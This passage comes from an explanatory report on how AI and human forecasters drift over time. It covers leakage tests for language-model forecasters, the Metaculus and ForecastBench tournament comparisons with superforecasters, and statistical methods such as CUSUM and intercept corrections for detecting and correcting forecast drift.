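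Researchers often try to prevent this leakage by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In this study, the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between remembered and unknown questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes those outcomes harder to suppress. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage on remembered questions than other models did, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage.

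Published training cutoffs are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend a few months beyond its stated cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it knows, although a company can still add newer facts to the system prompt.

Leakage is especially troublesome in economics, because economists usually test methods on past data. A statistical model can be refitted for each past date, but retraining a large language model for every quarter since 2005 would be far too expensive. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a check that takes little compute for whether a language model's results on past data can be trusted.

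The first test uses two prompts that differ only in the date, which is May 2005 in one and February 2030 in the other. Both give the same figures for the current American interest rate (3.0%), growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and ask for the interest rate a year later. Both also tell the model not to use any knowledge from after May 2002. If the model follows that instruction, the two forecasts should match. If they differ, the model has probably used what it learned in training about the years after 2005.

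Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, for interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed it. In one example, Kimi-K2 forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006, which matched the actual rate of 5%, and explained its forecast with lessons from the 1990s. An economist in 2005 could have reached the same number without knowing the outcome, so the test compares whole sets of forecasts.

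The second test lets the model use everything up to the forecast date, and is meant to detect what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. Even if the prompt contains only three numbers, a model also has the speeches, policy debates and news of the time for dates inside its training data, but it lacks that background for dates after its release. All three models failed this test too, but because they had also failed the first, the result does not separate the effect of missing background from that of leaked outcomes. Either way, a model's accuracy on past data is likely to overstate its accuracy in use.

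A failed test does not prove leakage, since a model might respond oddly to the year 2030. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the forbidden period to after August 2025 and tried forecast dates up to 2035. The forecasts varied somewhat, but mostly much less than they did between the real and fake dates.

Search engines can leak answers too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on questions about scientific results. Claude Sonnet scored 0.57 without search and 0.67 with it on yes/no questions published after its cutoff. When search was limited to pages from before the result, it scored 0.58, so most of the gain probably came from finding the published answer.

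### Does search stop the ageing?

Retrieval should supply some of the background missing from older training data. In Daily Oracle, Dai and colleagues used a keyword search to give models five news articles per question, all published before the outcome. The articles helped some models. Mixtral improved as the archive came closer to the outcome date, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the articles than without them. Llama-3-8B could also do worse if the archive ended before its training cutoff.

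Accuracy still declined over the years in every version of this test. But retrieval does not remove what a model learned about old outcomes in training, so the models still had an unfair advantage on the early questions. A decline with retrieval therefore does not prove that the models forecast worse as their training data aged.

Giving models recent news does not always improve their forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without ten news snippets per question. Averaged over the six subjects, the snippets improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21 and GPT-4.1's from 0.39 to 0.36, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. One model correctly expected that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, but after reading the snippets it decided that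 MATS meant the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer. With only 25 questions per subject, most differences between subjects are too small to trust.

Newer systems, which choose their own searches and read the pages, gain more consistently from search. Wang, Wang and Deng tested eight of them on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, using a filter to remove pages that contained later information. Search improved all eight. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from 0.21 to 0.17 and Kimi K3's from 0.24 to 0.18. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the best systems matched the market with search, and every model did worse than the market without it. Searching only an archive of pages saved before July gave about four-fifths of the gain, so leaked answers can't explain most of it.

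The gain from search correlated only weakly with a model's accuracy without it (a rank correlation of 0.24) and much more strongly with how many pages the model read (0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than most. These correlations are rough because there were only eight models, but they suggest that a model with good search depends less on what it learned in training.

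Outdated knowledge may still make forecasts worse. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, without search, to recall past events and then to forecast the answers to similar questions. Forecasts were clearly worse when a model misremembered the events, and only slightly worse when it didn't remember them at all. If this holds for outdated facts too, an ageing model would forecast better by recognising that its knowledge is old than by relying on it. But the study is observational, and it judged forecasts on unresolved questions by their distance from market prices.

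Some 2026 studies track accuracy over the life of a question rather than the age of a model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast the same events on several dates. With search, the average error fell as the event approached, and without search it stayed flat. In *ForecastGym* (2026), models scored better with evidence than without it at every horizon, but their scores with evidence did not improve as the event approached. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that nine of ten models with search did steadily worse relative to the market as a question neared its close. This was probably because the market price was improving faster than the models were, not because the models were ageing.

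None of these studies measured how accuracy changes with months since the training cutoff for models with search. Wang, Wang and Deng come closest, but all their questions share one date, so they test each model at only one age. The models also differ in many ways besides age. A controlled test would give an older and a newer version of the same model identical search tools and the same questions, and repeat this for several years.

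### Six months of economic nowcasts

A live test avoids leakage because the answer does not exist yet when the model makes its forecast. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one called LiveMacroEval in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all with web search, estimated sixteen American economic indicators every hour until the official figures came out between December 2025 and May 2026. Such estimates are called nowcasts because they cover a period that is ending or has just ended.

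The main score compares the models with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. For each release, the researchers converted the gap between the model's estimate and the consensus into the share-price movement that a surprise of that size has usually caused. They compared that predicted movement with the actual one around the release. The consensus scores 0, a perfect forecaster would score 1, and a model that does worse than the consensus scores below 0.

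GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively tying the consensus, and the other three models scored modestly below it. Inflation and retail sales accounted for most of the average model's shortfall, while the models did better on industrial activity and housing supply. A model that copied the consensus would score 0, but Zhao and colleagues found no sign of copying in three tests.

The hourly estimates show how search keeps a frozen model up to date. In early April 2026, GPT-5 estimated March inflation at around 2.7%. On 8 April, a report showed that petrol stocks had fallen sharply, and the Federal Reserve published minutes warning of inflation risks. GPT-5's estimate rose to about 3% that day, close to the figure published two days later.

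The test cannot show whether the models' errors drift, because its hundreds of thousands of nowcasts covered only five months of data. Most indicators had about five outcomes, too few for the mean-zero test to detect any but a very large bias. Pooling the sixteen indicators helps less than it seems to, because the same economic surprise can affect several of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the small number of releases.

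They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 again in July and August 2026, about a year after its listed cutoff. With the original instructions it scored −0.080, overestimating the size of surprises and getting their direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model, with one agent doing the research and another checking it, scored +0.020 over the same two months. Changing how the model was used therefore moved the score by 0.10 with the same training data. A smaller ageing effect would be hard to see unless the rest of the system stayed fixed for much longer.

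## What do forecasting tournaments show about machine errors over time?

Many tests of language models, such as Daily Oracle, include no people, so a fall in accuracy caused by harder questions can be mistaken for a model becoming outdated. Forecasting tournaments give people and machines the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Two tournaments have compared machines with expert forecasters since 2024. Both track the best machines available at the time, which developers replace every few months.

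### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which developers enter bots that research each question and submit a forecast. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions about events due between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours and closed an hour and a half later.

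Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see their forecasts.

For the comparison, Metaculus makes one team of the professionals and another of the ten best bots. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared ones cannot earn a bot its place. The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is

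100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where each probability is the one the team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave an event 60%, the professionals gave it 70% and it happened, the score is −15.4. This is a loss differential with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that the bots did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
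|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a p-value of 0.935, and the interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. At −0.26, the two teams were almost equally accurate.

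The professionals won by a statistically significant margin in every season of 2024 and 2025 except the fourth quarter of 2024. Metaculus points out that the true value might have been −15 throughout, although the four scores from those years look like a decline. Given their intervals, the scores differ from their average by about as much as chance would produce. The jump to −1.25 in spring 2026 is about four standard errors, far too large for chance. The further change in summer was not significant (p = 0.784).

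A single bad miss can move these averages. If the bots give 5% to an event that happens and the professionals give it 50%, the bots score −230 on that question, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, more than the gap in spring. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins.

### Why the series cannot show one system ageing

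Metaculus forms a new bot team each season, and developers may change their bots even during a season. The team's scores over time therefore describe a succession of systems rather than one frozen forecaster. They could improve every season even if each bot got worse with age.

The field also grew from 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 to 274 in summer 2026. The ten best bots in a larger field will usually be better, even if the average bot has not improved. The score also depends heavily on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 that summer.

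Metaculus's own bots come closer to a controlled comparison. They run different language models with nearly the same prompt, which has changed little since 2024, and they stay fixed throughout a season. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot using OpenAI's o3 was clearly the best. In spring 2026 it still ranked fourth of 65, with 8.5 points. The leader, which used GPT-5.1, had 11.3, and the two bots' intervals overlapped widely. So o3 had not fallen far behind newer models in under a year. But these points measure accuracy relative to the other bots, so they would not reveal a loss of accuracy that all the bots shared.

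Relative scores also can't show whether a bot is getting worse or its rivals are improving. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* found that other bots were gaining from quarter to quarter on a simple control bot that used GPT-4o, which could reflect either change or both.

According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's Gemini 2.5 Pro bot entered the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people, in both summer and autumn 2025. Among participants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it placed 37th of 51 and then 23rd of 42. These results show no sign that its forecasts got worse over time, but two ranks against different opponents, only a few months apart, are weak evidence.

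Differences in how a model runs can easily hide a small ageing effect. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 at its high reasoning setting and 4.6 at its standard setting, with the same training data.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasts made two years apart

The second tournament, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. Every two weeks it issues 500 new questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of violent events. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold.

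The human baseline has not been updated since 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so raw Brier scores are a poor measure of relative skill. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compared seven language models, the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of model for only 0.5%.

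ForecastBench therefore corrects each score for how hard the question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens, for a Brier score of 0.09. If the market price was 60%, the market's score is 0.16, and the forecaster beat it by 0.07. If the market price was 95%, the forecaster did worse than the market by about 0.09.

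The difficulty of a dataset question is estimated from how well all the AI systems did on it. None of the systems released in 2026 answered the superforecasters' questions in 2024, so the estimate has to link the two dates through systems whose periods of use overlap, and each link adds some error.

Ageing could distort these links because the estimate treats each system's ability as fixed. If frozen models got worse with age, the estimate would count their growing errors as a sign of harder questions, and newer systems would get undeserved credit for doing well on them. ForecastBench limits this by dropping models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). But the adjustment would still count any decline that all the systems shared within that year as harder questions, so the adjusted scores are poorly suited to detecting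 ageing.

### Parity in July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It tested whether the leading systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The Cassi system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events.

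There may be too little data to reveal a difference, though. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those, they beat the market's Brier score by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). The Cassi system beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). With intervals this wide, either could be well ahead of the other.

The institute warns that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

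AI reached parity sooner than most people expected. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents thought the milestone would mean little because the questions favoured machines.

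### A score that fell although the forecasts never changed

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as an index from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

The adjusted score includes the average difficulty of all the questions so far, which anchors the scale. On market questions, this average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 between April and August 2026. Dominus shows that this lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points, even though their forecasts date from 2024 and their margin over the market stayed at 0.0173.

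| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' margin over the market | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Best AI system's index, on the August scale | about 72 | 76.6 |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. Between the two dates, the best machine appears to gain less than a point and the superforecasters appear to get much worse. With the August anchor used for both dates, the superforecasters' scores don't change and the best machine gains almost five points.

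The anchor rose because newer questions were harder for the market. The platforms may have chosen more uncertain questions, or the world may have become less predictable, and the index cannot separate these causes. A persistence test on the index would show a strong trend in the superforecasters' errors, but that trend would come entirely from the index's scale.

An earlier change could cause worse confusion. The leaderboard file held Brier scores, where lower is better, until 4 March 2026 and index values afterwards, but the column names stayed the same. Dominus recommends quoting the margin over the market, which does not change once a question has resolved.

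### Good Judgment's objections and the replies

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the parity claim because superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, whereas in July 2024 they worked largely alone and forecast once. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. It therefore thinks the baseline understates what superforecasters can do, and expects that another one-off round would only produce a newer baseline that would go out of date in turn.

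Metaculus's professionals answer new questions every season and can talk to one another, which makes its results useful here. Good Judgment cited those results, noting that the professionals had led in every competition "by a large margin". Some weeks later, Metaculus published the near-tie of spring 2026. Two different designs now produce similar results, although Metaculus's professionals had only three days per question and the site's questions are all short-term.

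The company also suspects that the models copy market prices. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

To test this, Dominus calculated that someone who submitted the price they had seen would score 70.9 on the August scale, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for the Cassi system. Copying could therefore explain most of an ordinary system's score but not the best system's lead. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, about what a constant forecast of 50% would score. With the price, their median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 for submitting the price unchanged.

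The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some wrote that they had used them. Copying the live price at the time of forecasting would have scored 72.3, still well below the top system. But Dominus cannot show how any particular system reached its forecasts, because outside developers don't publish their prompts and a forecast close to the price may come from independent reasoning.

Good Judgment's third objection is that many questions reward access to data more than judgment. It says that even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, have answers in a database. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on those questions in July. The institute replies that market questions are the harder test, but this holds only to the extent that they differ from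 dataset questions.

Some respondents to the February survey also worried that, with many systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance. The data support this concern. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found 442 significantly worse than the market price and none significantly better. Without the correction, the Cassi system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better. Dominus considers it fair to test these two alone because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute chose the Cassi system because it led the same leaderboard, so its p-value is probably too low.

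Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says its superforecasters were certain of a cut in September 2025, when the market put the probability at a little over 90%. They also barely changed their forecasts in 2023, when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank briefly convinced traders that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. These cases suggest how a machine that follows prices could repeat the market's errors after a shock, but the company chose them, and its forecasters were right in both.

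### Accuracy over the life of a market

How well a machine does against a market also depends on when the comparison takes place. *TimeSeek* tested ten language models on 150 yes/no markets from the American exchange Kalshi, at five points between opening and closing. The models could search for pages from before each date but could not see the price. The study measured skill as

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

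so zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means that the market was better.

| Model, with search | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

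Claude's skill score can fall sharply even as its forecasts improve. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.20 at the opening and 0.04 just before closing. Claude's skill figures then imply Brier scores of 0.17 and 0.07, so its errors shrink by more than half.

The early results may make the models look better than they are. The study included only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, but half the markets lasted 89 days or more. A market that closed in November could have opened in August, and a model with an October cutoff might have learned some of what happened after it opened. The study also gives no confidence intervals.

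The models did best relative to the market when its price was between 40% and 60%, where seven of the ten beat it. All ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, Claude was more accurate in 81% of the uncertain cases but only 20% of the near-certain ones. Dominus found the same pattern in ForecastBench, where the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was nearest 50%. Dominus also found that half of all ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%.

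A tournament's mix of questions can therefore move its scores even if every forecaster stays the same. If the organisers switched to markets closer to resolution, the machines would seem to fall behind. Dominus checked whether this had distorted the comparison with superforecasters, and found that giving both sides the same mix of prices would change the humans' margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The mix matters more at Metaculus, where the bot team scored −2.5 on yes/no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones in spring 2026. A season with only numeric questions might have put it ahead, though Metaculus cautions that these groups are small.

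### Would a tournament notice a regime change?

A tournament that compares forecasters with one another can hide the errors they all make when a shock surprises them. In early 2021, two panels of professional forecasters expected American inflation of about 2% to 2.5%, far below what followed. A head-to-head score would have been near zero, although both panels were badly wrong.

Short-range questions are also poor at detecting outdated assumptions about a variable's normal level, because these bias long-range forecasts far more than short-range ones. FutureEval's questions close and resolve within a few months, so an outdated belief about where interest rates will settle in three years would hardly affect a system's score.

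FutureEval also has only six scores against professionals from two years, and it now runs three seasons a year. At that pace, it would take six years to collect the 18 periods that the mean-zero test needs for an even chance of detecting a moderate bias. A season counts as one period even if it has hundreds of questions. Metaculus gives lower weight to some related questions in the bots' tournament, but not to the questions that the professionals answer.

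Signed errors would reveal a regime change sooner than relative scores would. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This instruction builds in an assumption about what is normal, much like the average in an old inflation model. About 70% of questions on the site resolve as "no", and 67% did in spring 2026.

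Suppose the world became more eventful, and 45% of a season's yes/no questions resolved as "yes" while a bot still expected 33%. Its forecasts would be too low by 12 percentage points on average. With roughly 166 yes/no questions, as in spring 2026, that gap would be more than three standard errors if the questions were independent. The season's head-to-head score might not change if the professionals had made the same mistake. A change in who writes the questions could also raise the share of "yes" outcomes, so a test for change in the world would need questions of a consistent kind.

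### What a test on frozen entrants would need

The obvious remedy is to keep old systems in the tournament, but comparing them only with one another would not reveal a decline if they all got worse at the same pace, because their head-to-head results would stay the same.

The test therefore needs a reference that keeps up with the world, such as a live market price or professionals who answer new questions each season. If the gap between a frozen system and that reference widens with time since the system's training cutoff, ageing is the most likely explanation. Testing several frozen systems with different cutoffs would help confirm this, because a season of unusually hard questions would affect them all at once, while ageing would affect each at a different date.

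To measure how a system's errors change over time, tournament organisers must keep every part of it fixed, including the prompt, the reasoning setting and the way it combines several forecasts. Models with downloadable weights are safest because the organisers can store a copy. Search is harder to freeze because the search engine and the web both change. Running each model with and without search would show how much fresh information hides the effect of the model's training knowledge going out of date.

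ForecastBench's dataset questions suit this purpose because their templates can stay the same for years. The institute planned to update those questions in autumn 2026, which would break the series unless the old and new sets overlapped for a while. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes another suitable starting point, a leaderboard that runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions. A model would have to stay on the leaderboard long after its successors arrived, though.

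The test would also need many more shared questions than the roughly 100 a season that FutureEval has had. The standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions was about 42 in the second quarter of 2025 and about 18 in spring 2026. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change between two seasons, a tournament would need about 1,100 shared questions a season with a standard deviation of 42, or about 200 with a standard deviation of 18. It would need more if the questions were correlated.

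Researchers could shorten the wait for results by testing a frozen model on past events. With archived pages like those Wang and colleagues used, they could test it at several dates after its cutoff in one afternoon. They would still need human forecasts for comparison, which professionals could not fairly produce now because they know what has happened since.

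## How can drift be caught and corrected while a forecaster is in use?

A test on frozen systems takes years, but a company that forecasts electricity demand every hour has to notice drift within days. It needs an alarm that goes off soon after the errors change, and a correction to use until someone can repair or replace the model. Both rely on recent errors, so a run of bad luck can trigger either one even when the world hasn't changed.

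### Adding up the errors

The simplest alarm goes off when one error is unusually large, say more than three standard deviations from zero. It catches big, sudden faults but is slow to catch small, lasting ones. With a bias of one standard deviation, each error has about a 2% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes 44 periods on average to go off.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is much quicker because it also uses the errors before the latest one. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean credit it to E. S. Page, who introduced it in 1954. It keeps two running totals, one for each direction:

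up(t) = max(0, up(t−1) + e(t) − k)

down(t) = max(0, down(t−1) − e(t) − k)

Here e(t) is the latest error and k is the allowance, the amount an error must exceed to increase a total. The alarm goes off when either total passes a threshold h. The totals cannot drop below zero, so years of good forecasts cannot offset a new fault.

The table applies this to the twelve invented errors used earlier for the statistical tests. Their average jumps from 0 to 1 after the sixth error. The allowance is 0.25 and the threshold is 1.5.

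| Date | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Upward total | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.70 |

The alarm goes off at error 8, the second error after the break. The upward total was last zero on date 6, which correctly dates the start of the change to date 7.

A lasting bias of b adds an average of b − k per period to the running total, where k is the allowance, so the total takes roughly h/(b − k) periods to reach the alarm threshold h. With k = 0.25 and h = 1.5, that is 2 periods for a bias of 1, 6 for a bias of 0.5 and 30 for a bias of 0.3. A bias smaller than the allowance sets off the alarm only by chance. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* therefore sets the allowance at half the shift that the user wants to detect. According to the Aegean slides, this gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

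The documentation for SAS statistics software describes choosing the threshold by the average number of periods before an alarm, which should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. The approximate figures below assume independent, normally distributed errors and an allowance of half a standard deviation.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Periods between false alarms | Delay for a bias of one standard deviation |
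|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6 |
| 4 | 168 | 8 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 |

Each step up in the threshold adds about two periods of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. But false alarms add up across forecasts, so a shop that monitors 1,000 products every day would still get about two a day at the highest of these thresholds.

When successive errors tend to be similar, false alarms are much more common than the table suggests, because a chance run of errors in one direction quickly pushes up the total. Overlapping year-ahead forecasts produce such runs even when the forecaster is ideal, so they need a higher alarm threshold or a record thinned to reduce the overlap.

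### Alarms that learn what is normal

CUSUM measures errors against zero, but some quantities have no obvious target. A Brier score of 0.18, for example, may be good or bad depending on the questions. The Page-Hinkley test compares each new value x with the average of all values so far:

U(t) = sum over i from 1 to t of [x(i) − average of x(1) to x(i) − k]

It gives an alarm when U(t) rises more than h above its lowest value to date. A mirrored version detects falls. With the same k and h as before, the test gives an alarm at the ninth of the twelve errors, one date later than CUSUM, because the running average has already absorbed part of the shift.

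For the same reason, Page-Hinkley, unlike CUSUM, will not detect a bias that was there from the first day. Page-Hinkley suits losses better than signed errors. When run on squared errors, it also detects when a forecaster's errors become more scattered without becoming biased.

Both methods need an allowance that matches the shift, which the operator rarely knows in advance. The adaptive-window detector ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed in 2007, avoids this choice. It keeps a window of recent values and, after each new one, tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by too much, it drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, such as Brier scores, the limit is

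√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n(old) + 1/n(new)

Here n is the total number of values, n(old) and n(new) are the numbers of values in the two parts, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false cut at any one step.

This protection against false alarms requires a lot of data. With δ = 0.05 and six values on each side, the averages would have to differ by 1.07 to trigger an alarm, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. ADWIN needs about 1,200 questions on each side to detect a rise in the average Brier score from 0.15 to 0.25. A refined limit that accounts for the variance of the scores reduces this to a few hundred. ADWIN therefore suits hourly traffic or sales data far better than a forecasting tournament. Its main practical benefit is that the remaining window contains the data to use for refitting the model.

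### Waiting for outcomes

An alarm based on forecast errors cannot go off until the outcomes arrive. If a faulty software update takes effect today and the alarm needs two large errors, it will go off in four days for three-day weather forecasts issued daily. For year-ahead forecasts issued monthly, it will take thirteen months, and by then a year of faulty forecasts will already be in use.

The same system's short-range forecasts give a sooner but weaker warning. In the earlier shifted-average example, the bias one step ahead was about a fifth of the bias twelve steps ahead. An operator can also monitor how the forecast for a fixed date changes over time, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome. A CUSUM chart of these revisions would respond to a run like the Blue Chip panel's eleven increases in 2021, but it would not detect drift in a forecaster that never revises.

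Hendry argues that unusual movements in the data are not enough to identify a break. In the British money example, an alarm on money growth would have gone off for both models, although only the model that left out interest on chequing accounts had failed. Hendry concludes that only recent forecast errors can show whether a model has stopped matching the world.

### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

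The simplest repair, which economists call an intercept correction, is to add the latest error, or an average of recent ones, to the next forecast. Suppose the errors consist of a bias b plus independent noise with variance s². Without the correction, the mean squared error is b² + s². Adding the full latest error cancels the bias but also adds that error's noise, so the mean squared error becomes 2s². This correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

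For the twelve errors, correcting every forecast in this way reduces the mean squared error over dates 8 to 12 from 1.09 to 0.15. Over dates 2 to 6, when nothing was wrong, the correction raises the mean squared error from 0.05 to 0.17. It more than doubles because the errors on those dates tended to alternate in sign.

Differencing reaches the same result from another direction. The earlier model, y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + noise, fails when the average m moves. Subtracting the equation for the previous period removes m altogether, and the forecast becomes

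y(t−1) + r × (y(t−1) − y(t−2))

In the earlier example, with m rising from 100 to 105 and r = 0.8, the outcomes were 101, 101.8 and 102.44. The differenced model forecasts 100, 101.8 and 102.44, so only its first forecast is wrong. Its one-step-ahead forecast equals the original model's forecast plus that model's full latest error, so it also doubles the noise variance.

Hendry's calculations suggest that the added noise can be smaller in practice. Any model of a real economy omits some influences, but the latest change in the data includes their effects. If those influences change slowly, a forecast based on recent changes can be less noisy than the full model's.

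Hendry tried several such devices on the failed model of British money demand, for the twenty quarters from mid-1984:

- Differencing removed the persistent underforecasting and widened the range of uncertainty.
- Replacing the model's built-in growth rate with average growth over the previous four quarters also worked, until people had finished moving their money and growth slowed. The forecasts then began to drift off course.
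- An intercept correction, which could start only in 1986 because it needed some errors first, did least well of the three.

Hendry then applied the same corrections to the model with the right interest rate, which needed no repair. Differencing and the intercept correction did little harm beyond adding uncertainty. The growth adjustment made the forecasts poor because the model already accounted for the faster growth, so the adjustment counted it twice.

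The crudest device forecast that each quarter's growth would equal the last quarter's. Its errors averaged −0.01%, compared with 0.9% for the right model, but they varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.25% compared with 1.19%. Averaging growth over four quarters reduced the device's typical error from 2.25% to 1.8%. The right model's typical error was about 1.5%, but it had the advantage of using figures from the quarter it was forecasting.

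All these methods need at least one error from after the break, except Stevanović's inflation correction, which used errors from the 1970s. That correction depended on someone choosing the right decade.

### An exponentially weighted correction

A gentler correction moves only part of the way towards each new error, as does the residual memory that Xiong and colleagues added to the Aurora weather model. The table shows this kind of correction for the six errors after the break. The correction starts at zero, and each update adds 0.3 times the latest uncorrected error to 0.7 times the previous correction.

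| Date | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected error | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Correction | 0 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.90 | |
| Remaining error | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.20 | 0.47 |

The correction cuts the average error by about half and the mean squared error from 1.05 to 0.39. Most of the remaining error comes from the first two dates, when the correction was still small.

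The weight sets the trade-off between speed and noise. The figures below assume independent errors.

| Weight | Share of a shift left after five errors | Extra squared error when nothing is wrong | Smallest lasting bias worth correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 5% | 0.23 standard deviations |
| 0.3 | 17% | 18% | 0.42 standard deviations |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 standard deviation |

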